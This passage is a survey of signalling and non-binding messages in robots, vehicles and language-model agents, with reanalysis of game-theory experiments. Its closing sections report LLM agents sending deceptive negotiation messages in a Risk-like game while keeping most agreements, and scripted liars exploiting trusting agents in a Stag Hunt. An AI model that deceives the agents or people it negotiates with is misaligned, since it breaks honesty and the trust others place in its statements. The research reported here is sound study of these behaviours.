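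This model doesn't test whether cost makes signals honest. Its signals have no fixed meaning and reveal nothing about the sender, so they cannot be false, and their cost is small compared with the top payoff of 5. It is also unclear how much the signals helped in Snowdrift. In most meetings one agent cooperated and the other defected, which is equivalent to one agent yielding, but mutual defection remained common. Without signals, a third of agents would cooperate at equilibrium and 44 per cent of meetings would end in mutual defection. Abolhasani and colleagues found that average payoffs were enough to explain partial cooperation in this game. Cooperation rose when agents met and copied only their neighbours on a grid, which suggests that local conventions last longer than global ones.

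Verification penalises only agents that lie. If a designer checks one display in ten, the fine has to exceed 3,600 to cancel an expected gain of 360 from lying. An agent that starts with 2,000 units couldn't pay that, so the designer would have to catch at least 18 per cent of lies. Lies are hard to catch if the signal is a propensity. Under the rational rule, an honest agent with a propensity of 0.6 always continues against 0.4 and always leaves against 0.7, so the designer can't tell from its behaviour whether 0.6 was true.

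The designer could inspect the agent's program, or have agents display a value that others can calculate. Under the turn-taking rule, for example, an agent's current propensity follows from its base and its balance of wins and losses. If both are public, anyone can check the propensity it displays. Asking agents to announce a definite action also helps, because others can see when an agent says it will stay and then leaves.

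Agents can also remember who has lied to them. In his 1999 paper, Noble points out that cooperation built on returned favours requires animals to identify one another and remember who cooperated, which he thinks is uncommon outside primates. Artificial agents can do both easily if their identities cannot be copied or discarded. In the example with propensities of 0.6 and 0.4, believable displays raise an agent's average payoff per meeting from 17 to 90, a gain of about 73. A lie that gains 360 is therefore worthwhile unless the liar expects to meet at least five more opponents that know about the lie and ignore its displays.

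Evidence of bluffing builds up slowly. Suppose agents act directly on their propensities, and one of them displays a 0.9 propensity to stay. If the display is true, the agent has about a 1 per cent chance of leaving in four or more of ten first rounds. If its real propensity is 0.5, the chance is 83 per cent. Ten observations are thus enough to catch most agents that bluff this way, but opponents that yield at once never see whether the agent would have left. Agents that sometimes stay against a stronger display therefore protect the others as well as themselves, provided that they share what they learn.

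A binding commitment makes trust unnecessary. If an agent cannot leave, its opponent does best to leave at once for −90, since holding out for even one round would bring −140. But two agents that bind themselves at the same time will fight until one is exhausted, and if one binds itself first, it wins even if it barely needs the food. It is safer for both to commit beforehand to obey a coin toss. Each then averages 90 per meeting, as under the rational rule with honest displays, and has nothing to lie about. Displayed propensities are better than a coin toss only if they convey useful information, such as which agent is hungrier, and an agent that isn't hungry has an incentive to claim that it is.

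## Signals between robots and between vehicles

Robots programmed by the same designer have no reason to bluff, but a display is still useful only if it is better than a coin toss at deciding which robot should go first and saves more time than it takes. Roboticists have measured both in corridors too narrow for two robots to pass.

### Robots that meet in a corridor

Richard Vaughan and colleagues simulated this problem in 2000. Their robots carried goods back and forth between two places, and when two met at a narrow point, one had to back out. Each robot set its own level of "aggression", and the more aggressive one went through, which is the rational rule with aggression in place of propensity.

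*Rage Amongst the Machines* (Zuluaga, 2005) describes a display that needs no radio. Two robots each reverse while the other is closer than a certain distance, which ranges from 45 cm for the most aggressive robot to 2.45 m for the least. The more aggressive robot reaches its distance sooner and drives forward, so the other robot, still too close, keeps reversing until it is out of the way. A small random addition to each distance breaks ties. People can read such movements too, and *Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction* (Vaughan and Thomas, 2019) presents a behaviour meant to make people recognise a robot's right of way at a door.

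Vaughan and colleagues tried setting the level at random, by how much free space the robot saw behind itself, and by a fixed rank. All three methods worked better than having no display, but none worked better than the others.

Zuluaga looked for a way to set aggression levels so that the right robot would win. Suppose two robots meet in a 10-metre corridor after one has covered 8 metres and the other 2. If the first backs out, it wastes 16 metres, 8 driving back and 8 covering the same ground again later. If the second backs out, it wastes only 4. Choosing at random wastes 10 on average. The robot that has put in more effort should therefore win, because that wastes the least travel.

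A robot can measure this effort as the time since it began its trip, or only as the time since it entered the narrow stretch. Zuluaga tested both measures with teams of six simulated robots in an office building and in a larger building with longer narrow corridors. The table gives the average number of trips per team:

| Building | No display | Random level | Effort over the whole trip | Effort in the narrow stretch |
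|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Office, first series** | 28 | 87 | 80 | not tested |
| **Larger building, first series** | 25 | 66 | 113 | not tested |
| **Office, second series** | not tested | 66 | 64 | 75 |
| **Larger building, second series** | not tested | 64 | 90 | 90 |

(The two series ran on different computers, which changed how the simulated robots behaved, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

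Most of the gain in the office came from having any way to decide. Without a display, a blocked robot moved at random until its path was clear. Random levels tripled the number of trips, to 87 of the 126 that six robots could have made without getting in each other's way.

Effort over the whole trip was a poor guide in the office because the narrow corridor lay about halfway between the two destinations. Robots that met there had usually spent similar amounts of time on their trips, so their levels were close and their fights were long. In the larger building, the narrow corridors were longer and off-centre, so the robots' levels differed more and a wrong choice led to more wasted driving. Effort in the narrow stretch was a good guide in both buildings. Zuluaga attributes part of its success to robots forming chains that travelled in the same direction, which led to fewer meetings.

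Neither measure includes robots further back. If a lone robot has gone further into a corridor than the first robot in a queue, the whole queue has to reverse, even though it would be quicker for the lone robot to back out. The robots can't avoid this because they can't detect when they are facing a queue.

Zuluaga also tried the method on two real robots, which drove in opposite directions round a loop with two corridors a metre wide. The reversing display didn't work there because the robots could only tell two levels apart if the distances differed by about 40 cm, so ten levels would have required 4 metres of free space. Zuluaga replaced the display with a "staring contest", in which both robots stop and wait until the less aggressive one gives up.

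In a simulation of this loop, robots that used effort in the narrow stretch did 21 per cent more work than robots with random levels. The robots spent about the same share of their time fighting under both methods, so the gain came from which robots won the fights. The real robots also did more work when they used effort in the narrow stretch, but each method had only three 20-minute trials, which is weak evidence for the size of the gain.

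### When choosing the right winner takes too long

In 2012, Mitra and Shell tested whether identifying the right winner is worth the time it takes (*Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*). They used two disc-shaped robots 33 cm across and a passage about 53 cm wide. One robot's route was about twice as long as the other's, so it drove 10 laps while the other drove 20.

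These robots had only bump sensors and sensors for following walls and detecting marks on the floor. When two robots bumped into each other, each backed off and then drove forward until they bumped again. The further a robot had come through the passage, the less it backed off, so the robot that had come further gradually pushed the other out. When ranks were fixed, the lower-ranked robot turned round and left.

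The display worked well when the robots met near one end of the passage. Near the middle, both had come about equally far, so they backed off by similar amounts and kept bumping into each other at nearly the same place. Mitra and Shell compared passages between 3.35 and 4.7 metres long. The display did worse as the passage got longer, and fixed rank outperformed it when the robots met near the middle of a long passage. Each result is an average of only three runs.

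Mitra (2011), in a master's thesis of the same title, fitted formulas to the time these meetings took. If the lower-ranked robot has covered a share *g* of the passage, fixed rank settles the meeting in 20*g* + 2.9 seconds per metre of passage. For the display, the time per metre is 1/(0.1609 − 0.29*p*), where *p* appears to be the distance from the nearer end as a share of the length. For a 4.7-metre passage, the formulas give these times in seconds:

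| Distance from the nearer end | Display | Fixed rank, if the right robot yields | Fixed rank, if the wrong robot yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% of the length** | 36 | 23 | 98 |
| **25%** | 53 | 37 | 84 |
| **40%** | 105 | 51 | 70 |
| **50%** | 296 | 61 | 61 |

The 296-second figure is rough, since the spread in Mitra's data is consistent with anything from about 210 to 500 seconds. But driving through the whole passage takes only 94 seconds, so even the lowest figure is more than twice that.

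If fixed rank picks the right robot half the time, it takes 61 seconds on average wherever the robots meet. The display is faster only if they meet in the 29 per cent of the passage nearest either end. When meetings are spread evenly along the passage, the display averages 75 seconds, 14 more than fixed rank, even though Mitra's data imply that it picks the right robot 97 per cent of the time.

This comparison leaves out the distance the loser has to cover again after it backs out. It also leaves out the distance the winner moves forward during the retreat, which is the same, so the two cancel out.

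### Giving up early

Mitra and Shell's "cutting your losses" rule aims to keep the display's accuracy and shorten the fight. After a set number of bumps, each robot checks whether it has gained or lost ground, and a robot that has lost ground retreats. They compared this early verdict with the result of the full fight:

| Result of the full fight | Verdict after one bump: winning | Verdict after one bump: losing |
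|---|---|---|
| **Win** | 48.08% | 1.92% |
| **Loss** | 7.69% | 42.31% |

The verdict was wrong in 9.6 per cent of cases, but most of these errors were harmless. A false verdict that a robot is winning only prolongs the fight. The serious error, in which a robot retreats from a fight it would have won, happened in 1.92 per cent of cases. Waiting for two or three bumps reduced the error further but took longer.

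The percentages are consistent with 26 fights, each counted from both sides. If so, the serious error occurred once in 52 cases. The rule is promising, but its true error rate could be several times higher than this or close to zero.

Under an even simpler rule, which doesn't require measuring effort, each robot repeatedly backs off by a random distance and drives forward again until one has left the passage. The robot that is further in tends to win because its opponent has a shorter distance to back out. In Mitra's simulations, a robot's chance of winning rose linearly with the distance it had come.

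Mitra gives this rule an accuracy score of 0.5, no better than chance, because of an arithmetic slip. The formula in the thesis gives 0.75, which means that the right robot wins three-quarters of meetings if they are spread evenly along the passage. However, the fights are very long, with hundreds of bumps in simulated meetings near the middle. The 2012 paper's table lists the method as cheap, but the thesis lists it as costly, and the number of bumps supports the thesis.

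### How fixed rank can starve a robot

Fixed rank saves time at each meeting, but it can stop one robot from doing any work. Mitra and Shell built a simulator from their measurements and varied the length of each robot's route outside the passage. When the passage was 30 metres long and each robot had 15 metres of route outside it, the higher-ranked robot completed more than 15 laps in 20,000 seconds and the lower-ranked robot completed none. The lower-ranked robot met the other on every attempt to cross and had to leave.

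With the aggression display, the same two robots completed about equal numbers of laps. When each had 30 metres outside the passage, the display doubled the lower-ranked robot's laps and only slightly reduced the other's. The robots met often, but always near the ends of the passage, where the display is quick.

Fixed rank worked better on other routes. When both robots had 145 metres outside the passage, they seldom met, and when they did, the higher-ranked one was about to leave the passage anyway. The right robot therefore won without a long fight. When the higher-ranked robot had 20 metres outside and the other 145, the lower-ranked robot again made almost no progress. Mitra and Shell's remedy was to reverse the ranks, because the robot with the longer route always won when the robots used the display.

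A designer who knows the routes can therefore often choose a good ranking in advance, and the robots won't need to display anything. For unfavourable combinations of routes, Mitra and Shell suggest adding a short wait to one robot's route so that the robots meet near an end of the passage or don't meet at all. However, their simulator applied measurements from passages under 5 metres long to passages of 10 to 150 metres, so the lap counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

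### Sharing a planned path

Robots can avoid meeting at all by sharing their planned paths, whereas a level of aggression helps only once they have met. A drone, for example, can plan its position at every moment for the next few seconds and broadcast this trajectory to the others, which treat it as a moving obstacle. Before switching to a new trajectory, the drone checks the new one against every trajectory it has received. If it finds a clash, it keeps to its old trajectory, which must end where it can safely stop or hover.

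This check can fail when messages are delayed. Suppose messages take 0.1 seconds to arrive, and two drones choose routes through the same gap within 0.05 seconds of each other. Each checks its new trajectory against the other's old one, finds no clash and switches to the new one. If each is flying towards the other at 5 metres per second, they will be a metre closer before either learns of the problem.

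The drones can prevent this by waiting. Each broadcasts its new trajectory as a proposal and stays on the old one for at least the longest possible delay. It switches only if nothing it receives in that time clashes with the proposal. The drone that proposes later always receives the earlier proposal before it switches, so the two can't both switch to clashing trajectories.

If two drones propose new trajectories at almost the same time, each may receive the other's proposal, and both will stay on their old trajectories. They are safe, but neither uses the gap. If their clocks are synchronised, they can accept the earlier proposal.

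Waiting also makes plans less up to date. A drone flying at 5 metres per second travels half a metre in a 0.1-second wait and 5 metres in a one-second wait. Waiting doesn't help if a message never arrives, so the drones still need sensors to detect one another.

Cars can share intended manoeuvres in a similar way, and can also request room from other cars. A car that wants to change lanes can broadcast both the path it will follow if nobody helps and the path it would prefer. If a car behind in the other lane drives 2 metres per second slower for five seconds, it opens up another 10 metres of space, and it broadcasts its own planned path so that the first car can anticipate the gap. If the car behind doesn't respond, the first car stays in its lane.

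Other cars can also check whether a car is following the path it published. If the car announces that it will slow by 2 metres per second every second but keeps its speed instead, after one second it will be moving 2 metres per second faster than it announced. The other cars can measure this difference long before the paths cross.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, some agents have learned to send each other summaries of what they are about to do. These summaries are typically lists of numbers that only agents trained together can interpret, so they are of little use between cars from different manufacturers. Agents built on language models can now state their plans in words instead.

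### Movement, rules and messages at an intersection

Human drivers rarely send each other explicit messages. They mostly watch how others move and rely on traffic rules. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) models what movement, rules and messages each contribute when two cars approach an intersection on crossing paths.

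Schumann and colleagues' model uses active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Each simulated driver estimates where the other car might go, compares possible plans and picks the one with the best expected result. Both cars start at 10 metres per second, with car A 65 metres from the intersection and car B between 65 and 90 metres away. They ran 50 simulations for each of six starting positions.

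| What the drivers can use | Deadlocks when both cars start equally far away | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| **Movement only** | nearly half | a car at least 5 metres ahead always goes first |
| **Movement and traffic rules** | 20% | deadlocks also occur when one car starts well ahead |
| **Movement and messages** | none | the cars resolve every conflict |
| **All three** | none | a few deadlocks at other starting positions |

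When two cars' paths cross, their movement is enough to settle which goes first if one is clearly ahead. The car behind brakes first, and once the leading driver notices, the leading car can cross without slowing down. At 10 metres per second, a lead of 5 metres is only half a second. If the cars start level, small random differences in braking may still put one ahead. Otherwise both stop, and neither moves because each driver expects that the other might pull out at any moment.

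In the model, each car has a stop sign, and whichever car is closer to the intersection has priority. These rules help when the cars start level, because even a tiny lead gives one of them priority. But each driver's estimate of the other car's position is slightly out of date, so each may conclude that the other has priority, and they get stuck.

The rules also cause problems that movement alone does not. A car that starts well behind another can brake late and hard and be ahead by the time it has slowed enough to comply with the stop sign. Then either it goes first or both cars stop.

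Each driver can ask what the other intends and can signal that it will yield. Asking takes some effort, so a driver asks only when it is uncertain enough about the other's intention. A driver that notices the question and expects to arrive second signals that it will yield. The driver that asked then assumes the other is unlikely to cross and goes ahead, even if the traffic rules gave the other priority.

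Messages had a perfect record partly because of how Schumann and colleagues built the model. Its simulated drivers believe yield signals, see them equally well from any distance and never misunderstand them. The program also makes drivers reconsider their plans as soon as they perceive a yield signal. Real drivers may miss a hand gesture behind a windscreen. Schumann and colleagues did not compare the results with data from human drivers, so the percentages apply only to the model.

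### A false signal to yield

Schumann and colleagues then programmed car B to keep driving at a constant speed while signalling that it would yield. This is the opposite of a bluff, because B understates its intention to continue. In a contest over food, the signaller would only lose the food, but at an intersection such a signal can cause a crash by leading the other driver to think it is safe to cross.

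Most of the collisions happened when A started between about 3.5 and 5.5 metres ahead. That lead was large enough to make the signal believable but too small for A to cross safely if the signal was false. With a larger lead, A got through before B arrived, and with a smaller one, A recognised the danger early enough to brake.

In one run, A had a lead of 4 metres. After 4.4 seconds, it decided to speed up slightly and cross first. As B kept going, A gradually lost confidence in the signal, and after 5.8 seconds it decided to brake, too late to do more than reduce the force of the crash. If A started 65 metres away, as in the other simulations, it had less than 7 metres left. Stopping from 10 metres per second in that distance requires braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road.

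An automated car can avoid this by setting a deadline for the other car to start braking. Suppose A expects a yielding car to brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. B would need 25 metres to stop, so from 69 metres away it would have to start braking within 4.4 seconds. If it hasn't, A can disregard the signal with 21 metres left and stop in that distance by braking at 2.4 metres per second squared. These distances ignore the length of the cars and A's reaction time, so a real system would need an earlier deadline. But an early deadline also makes A disregard signals from honest drivers who brake late, and then both cars may stop.

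## Non-binding messages between language-model agents

When an agent built on a language model, a program trained to produce text, writes "I'll wait" to another agent, its message is cheap talk. The agent can still go ahead, just as a driver who signals that she will yield can still drive on.

Economists disagree about non-binding messages much as biologists disagree about threats. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject the common assumptions that talk generally leads to efficient results and that nobody should believe it. What talk can achieve depends on how much an agent gets when it gives way.

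### What announcements can achieve

In the Battle of the Sexes game, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other opera. Each gets 2 points for meeting at their own favourite event, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 if they end up apart. If they can't talk and neither has a reason to give way, the equilibrium is for each to pick their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then meet on four evenings in nine, and each averages 0.67 points. Either would do better by always giving in to a partner who insisted, which would earn them 1 point.

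Now suppose that both announce an event at the same time before they choose. If they name the same event, they go there. If not, they ignore the announcements and choose at random as before. One person's average payoff is then:

| | Partner names own favourite | Partner gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Names own favourite** | 0.67 | 2 |
| **Gives way** | 1 | 0.67 |

Each partner should name their own favourite 80 per cent of the time, because the other then does equally well by insisting or giving way. The announcements match on 32 per cent of evenings, the couple meets on 62 per cent, and each partner's average payoff is 0.93.

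Further rounds of announcements add little. A second round after a mismatch raises the average to 0.996. No number of rounds can raise it above 1, because people give way only if they gain from it, and giving way never brings more than 1. If they tossed a coin together and followed the result, they would always meet and average 1.5. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, reached the same conclusion for firms deciding whether to enter a market that can support only one. Talk helped the firms coordinate, but not completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

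In the Hawk–Dove game with a resource worth 100 and an injury cost of 200, the same procedure does not raise the agents' average payoff. Each agent announces either "I'll attack" or "I yield". If exactly one says it will yield, both do as they said. Otherwise, each attacks half the time and averages 25. Announcing an attack always gives an agent a higher payoff, 25 instead of 0 if its opponent also announces an attack and 100 instead of 25 if its opponent says it will yield. Both agents therefore always announce an attack and still average 25, whereas they would average 50 if a shared coin toss decided which of them attacks and which yields.

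If both agents announce "I yield", that doesn't count as an agreement here, because either could then attack and take the whole 100 instead of the 50 it would get by sharing.

Changing the penalty for injury doesn't help, because random play averages more than 0 whenever that penalty exceeds the value of the resource. If two yielding agents waste the resource, random play averages 0. An agent then loses nothing by saying that it will yield, but still has no reason to say so. The same is true of Scheutz and Schermerhorn's 2004 payoffs, where the equilibrium in which both agents behave alike brings −90, the same as leaving at once.

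These calculations assume that the agents are alike, interact once and speak at the same time. If only one player can speak in the Battle of the Sexes, that player names their own favourite and the other does best to go along, so they always meet, and the choice of speaker decides where in place of the coin toss.

### When an agent should believe an announcement

The calculations also assume that agents act on announcements that fit together. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes a dispute about when they should. Farrell suggested believing an announcement if the sender would want to carry it out once the other agent believed it. The game theorist Robert Aumann added the condition that the sender would not want to make the same announcement while planning something else.

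"I'm going to the football" passes both tests, since someone going to the opera would want their partner there too. "I'll attack" passes only Farrell's test, because an agent that plans to yield also gains if its opponent backs off. "I yield" passes both, since an agent that plans to attack doesn't want its opponent to attack as well. But under the assumptions above, no agent in the Hawk–Dove game has a reason to say "I yield".

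Aumann's condition also matters in the Stag Hunt, where hunters catch a stag only if all of them go after it, while anyone can catch a hare alone. Suppose two hunters get 9 each for a stag, and a hare is worth 8 if the other hunter went after the stag and 7 if not. A hunter who plans to catch a hare gains 1 by persuading the other to hunt the stag, so the message "I will hunt the stag" is not reliable. If a hare is worth the same in both cases, that motive to lie disappears.

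### Contested resources and mutual trust

Most experiments with language-model agents use games of this kind, but only some involve a contested resource. Snowdrift, another name for the Hawk–Dove game, does, and the Battle of the Sexes partly does, because each agent wants to attend its own preferred event, though both would rather give way than fail to meet.

The Stag Hunt tests only trust, because all the hunters want the same result and the risk is that someone won't turn up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Each agent therefore has to trust another that is tempted to exploit it, and neither can solve the problem by yielding.

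The experiments also measure different things. Messages can change what agents do even if the agents don't keep to what they announced, and payoffs can fall even when agents cooperate more.

### Repeated Snowdrift

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports the closest test of a contested resource. The study used four small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each agent played ten rounds against a copy of itself without knowing the number in advance. In half of the games, each agent wrote one short sentence at the start of every round and saw the other's only after both had finished.

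Lorè and colleagues used four games and six settings, such as business rivals or close friends. They ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game and setting, with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

Their Snowdrift game has the same payoffs as the one Abolhasani and colleagues used: 3 each if both agents yield, 1 for a lone yielder and 5 for its opponent, and nothing if neither yields. At the equilibrium for a single meeting, each agent averages 1.67. Since yielding to an opponent that doesn't yield brings only 1, announcements should achieve nothing, as in the calculation above. The experiment had a different result:

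| | Equilibrium for a single meeting | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both yield** | 11% | 48% | 75% |
| **Exactly one yields** | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| **Neither yields** | 44% | 25% | 6% |
| **Average payoff** | 1.67 | 2.25 | 2.81 |

Payoffs rose because in more pairs both agents yielded, which in this game is as good for the pair as one yielding. The agents did not become better at deciding which of them should yield, as exactly one agent yielded in fewer pairs than before.

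When only one agent can use a resource, such as a doorway, it goes unused if both agents yield. If the payoff for both yielding had been zero in this experiment, the same choices would have given each agent 0.80 without messages and 0.55 with them. The agents might have chosen differently under those payoffs, but the experiment doesn't show that messages help two agents at a doorway.

Because the agents met ten times, the single-meeting calculation doesn't rule out what happened. An agent that yields in one round can stop in later rounds if the other takes advantage, so two agents can keep yielding to each other without a binding promise.

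Much of the improvement also reflects how strangely two of the models, Qwen and Granite, played without messages. Nearly all the Qwen agents alternated between yielding and not yielding from round to round. In 514 of 600 Qwen pairs, the two agents alternated in step, so both yielded in one round and neither did in the next, for an average payoff of 1.5. In another 69 pairs, the agents alternated out of step, so they took turns perfectly and averaged 3. Most Granite pairs also alternated in step.

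Messages largely ended this switching. They raised the average payoff by 1.22 for Qwen and 0.87 for Granite, but only by 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Falcon. Qwen and Granite therefore account for 93 per cent of the average gain.

The switching probably had little to do with conflict. It also appeared in a game called Harmony, where the agents have no conflict to settle because each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Messages raised payoffs there by 1.04, nearly twice as much as in Snowdrift. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer, but they did not test this by presenting earlier rounds differently.

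### Whether the words matter

To test whether a message's content mattered, Lorè and colleagues took saved games, changed only the latest message, and calculated how likely the agent was to switch from one round to the next. A simulation of signals needs a similar test, with scrambled displays.

For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced the chance of switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message. Four unrelated remarks, beginning "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7 points, but the same remarks presented as a message from the partner raised it by 8 points. Qwen's choices therefore depended on what the partner said, though some of the effect came from having any text.

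For Falcon, the unrelated remarks worked as well as the partner's message. For Gemma and Granite, the partner's message made almost no difference compared with no message. In every model, it did better than nonsense attributed to the partner. These figures combine all four games and cover only the immediate effect of one message. Granite's large improvement in actual play must have come from something else, such as writing its own messages or what happened in earlier rounds.

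Lorè and colleagues also tested standard messages after different moves by the partner. If Gemma's partner had just cooperated, a message about putting its own score first made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch than a message about mutual benefit. If the partner had just defected, the selfish message made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch. A message's effect depended on what the sender had just done, so an average over all situations can hide most of that effect.

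None of this shows whether the agents did what they said they would do. Lorè and colleagues instructed the agents not to disclose their planned actions, so their sentences often didn't signal intent, and there was no announced action to compare with what they did.

### One word in a Stag Hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four agents play a Stag Hunt for three rounds. Before choosing what to hunt, each agent can broadcast a single word, which it can use to state its plan. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10. Otherwise, those that hunted the stag get nothing and those that hunted hares get 3.

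When the four agents ran on different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3), one-word messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent. With two pairs of agents from the same model families, cooperation was 52.2 per cent without messages and 100 per cent with them. In rounds where the agents cooperated, 73 per cent of the words they sent were "stag". Madmoun and Lahlou found vaguer words such as "together" less effective, probably because they don't name an action.

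Payoffs rose with cooperation, and in the groups of paired models the average total over three rounds increased from 17.9 to the maximum of 30. This agrees with the theory, in which an agent should hunt the stag if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the other three will too, and an agent that plans to hunt a hare gains nothing by claiming otherwise.

Messages had a worse effect in a second game, in which four agents could each put up to 20 tokens into a shared pot in every round. Madmoun and Lahlou multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each one it put in. Agents could also spend a token to make another agent lose three. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the maximum, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall to the exploitation and punishment of agents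 that signalled cooperation.

Under the stated rules, agents making these contributions for ten rounds without any punishment would have earned about 258 tokens each without messages and 285 with them. Comparing these figures with the actual payoffs suggests that losses from punishment more than doubled with messages, from about 73 to 158 tokens per agent. Even agents that kept all their tokens and never punished anyone would have had 200.

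When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier to 4, agents that could exchange messages contributed everything and earned an average payoff of 480, compared with 457.9 without messages. They describe 480 as optimal, but ten rounds of full contributions should yield 800 under their rules. Some detail of the rules or scoring must be missing, so the payoffs in this second game are less reliable than the contribution rates.

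### Agents that announce one thing and do another

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, added liars to the same Stag Hunt. A "Byzantine" agent, a term from research on unreliable computers, always broadcasts "stag" and then hunts a hare. The liars were not language models but followed a fixed script. Each game lasted five rounds, and El Mir and colleagues ran 20 games with each number of liars:

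| Liars among the four agents | Honest agents hunting stag, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Average payoff of an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 98% | 91% | 85% | 8.0 |
| **1** | 98% | 43% | 38% | 1.5 |
| **2** | 100% | 23% | 33% | 1.7 |

One liar is enough to make every stag hunt fail, since success requires all four agents. Nearly all the honest agents believed the first announcement, and many kept hunting the stag after seeing the hunt fail. If they had all switched to hares, each would have received 3 per round. With two liars, more of the honest agents stopped hunting the stag after the first round, so their payoff was slightly higher than with one liar.

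After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually hunted hares for the rest of the game and averaged a payoff of 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama agents usually kept trying to cooperate and averaged 0.45. In the fifth round of one game, after four failed hunts, a Qwen agent wrote that the repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust.

El Mir and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Llama and DeepSeek. Both models usually gave up on the stag after a betrayal, and GPT-4o sometimes hunted a hare from the start. In one such case, it reasoned that differences in capitalisation between the other agents' words might be a sign of uncertainty. GPT-4o kept hunting the stag more often in larger groups, so a model's reaction to lies isn't necessarily fixed.

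The honest agents were slower to give up on a liar that hunted the stag half the time. Their cooperation fell gradually from 97 to 48 per cent, and all four agents hunted the stag in 12 per cent of rounds. The liar's average payoff was 2.64 and the honest agents' was 2.37. The uncertainty in each figure is more than twice the difference between them, though El Mir and colleagues treat the difference as an advantage for the liar. The liar and the honest agents all did worse than an agent that hunts a hare in every round.

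The liars in these experiments spoil the hunt for others and gain nothing by lying. An agent that hunts a hare gets 3 whatever it has said, and the liar gives up the chance of 10. In a contest over food, by contrast, an agent can get the food by lying. The experiments therefore show how trusting language-model agents can be, but not how often they would lie if they could gain from it.

### Who sees whose message

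El Mir and colleagues also limited which words each agent could see, without any liars. In a ring, each agent sees the words of its two neighbours. In a star, one central agent sees every word and the others see only the central agent's. Some agents knew about these limits, while others simply received fewer words. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four hunted the stag:

| Arrangement | Agents knew who saw what | Agents did not know |
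|---|---|---|
| **Everyone sees every word** | 70% | 100% |
| **Ring** | 5% | 100% |
| **Star** | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents stop cooperating when they start to think about what the unseen players might do. Missing words cannot explain the collapse in cooperation, since agents in the ring cooperated perfectly when they didn't know that any words were missing.

That is plausible, but the instructions differed in other ways too. Agents that knew about the limits also read the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which could cause doubt. Agents that didn't know about the limits weren't told how many players there were and didn't see what hidden players had done in earlier rounds. Even when everyone saw every word, cooperation was 30 points lower under the instructions that mentioned the limits. A fair test would change only the sentence about who sees what.

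El Mir and colleagues also put a liar in the star. The honest agents then hunted the stag 13 per cent of the time if the liar was in the centre and 28 per cent if it wasn't. Without a liar, agents in the star that knew the limits hunted the stag only 24 per cent of the time. The liar therefore did clear additional harm only from the centre, where every other agent saw its word, although El Mir and colleagues conclude that the two problems make each other worse.

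### Messages that made coordination worse

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* that messages generally reduced coordination in the Battle of the Sexes, where theory predicts a benefit. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, in one-round and ten-round games. They instructed each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, and ran every combination ten times with messages and ten times without.

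In their version, the agent that gets its favourite receives 10 and the other receives 7, but both receive nothing if they choose differently. The method above predicts that agents that can't talk will choose the same option 48 per cent of the time and receive 4.1 on average. With one round of announcements, it predicts 71 per cent and 6.1.

Without messages, GPT-4o agents almost always chose differently from each other at first, but they reached moderate coordination over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and ended up less coordinated than without them. Llama agents also improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. In Vietnamese, however, Llama agents earned as much or more with messages. The results varied widely, so the size of the harm from messages is uncertain.

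Buscemi and colleagues don't establish why messages failed. They measured the length and vocabulary of the messages but not whether agents did what they had announced. Two agents that each offer to accept the other's choice will fail to coordinate, as will two that each insist on their own. The messages also left more room for a vague or conditional plan than the single words in the Stag Hunt, since they were typically 370 to 720 characters per round in the ten-round games.

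In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages improved results for Llama agents in Arabic and in most of the English games, but made them worse in Vietnamese. For GPT-4o, messages made results slightly worse in all three languages. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation in this game, but only some of their results support this. A designer who tests messages in one language with one model can't assume that they will work in another language or with another model.

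### Whether agents keep their agreements

Researchers can measure whether agents do what they say only if the agents' promises are specific enough to check. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a conquest game based on Risk, which is much richer than the other games discussed here. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two assigned regions wins. Players can negotiate in private and make promises, such as not to attack each other, but nothing enforces them.

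A mixed group of agents drawn from six Gemini, Grok and GPT models kept 70.2 per cent of its agreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 77.7 per cent, and human players kept 65.4 per cent. Chance could easily explain the difference between humans and the mixed group, but is unlikely to explain the larger one between humans and Gemini.

An agent can keep its agreements and still deceive others, because it can hide its real aim without breaking a promise. O'Neill and colleagues used the agents' private reasoning to identify deceptive messages, and found them in 20.2 per cent of the mixed group's negotiations and 31.2 per cent of Gemini's. Yet Gemini kept more of its agreements than the mixed group did.

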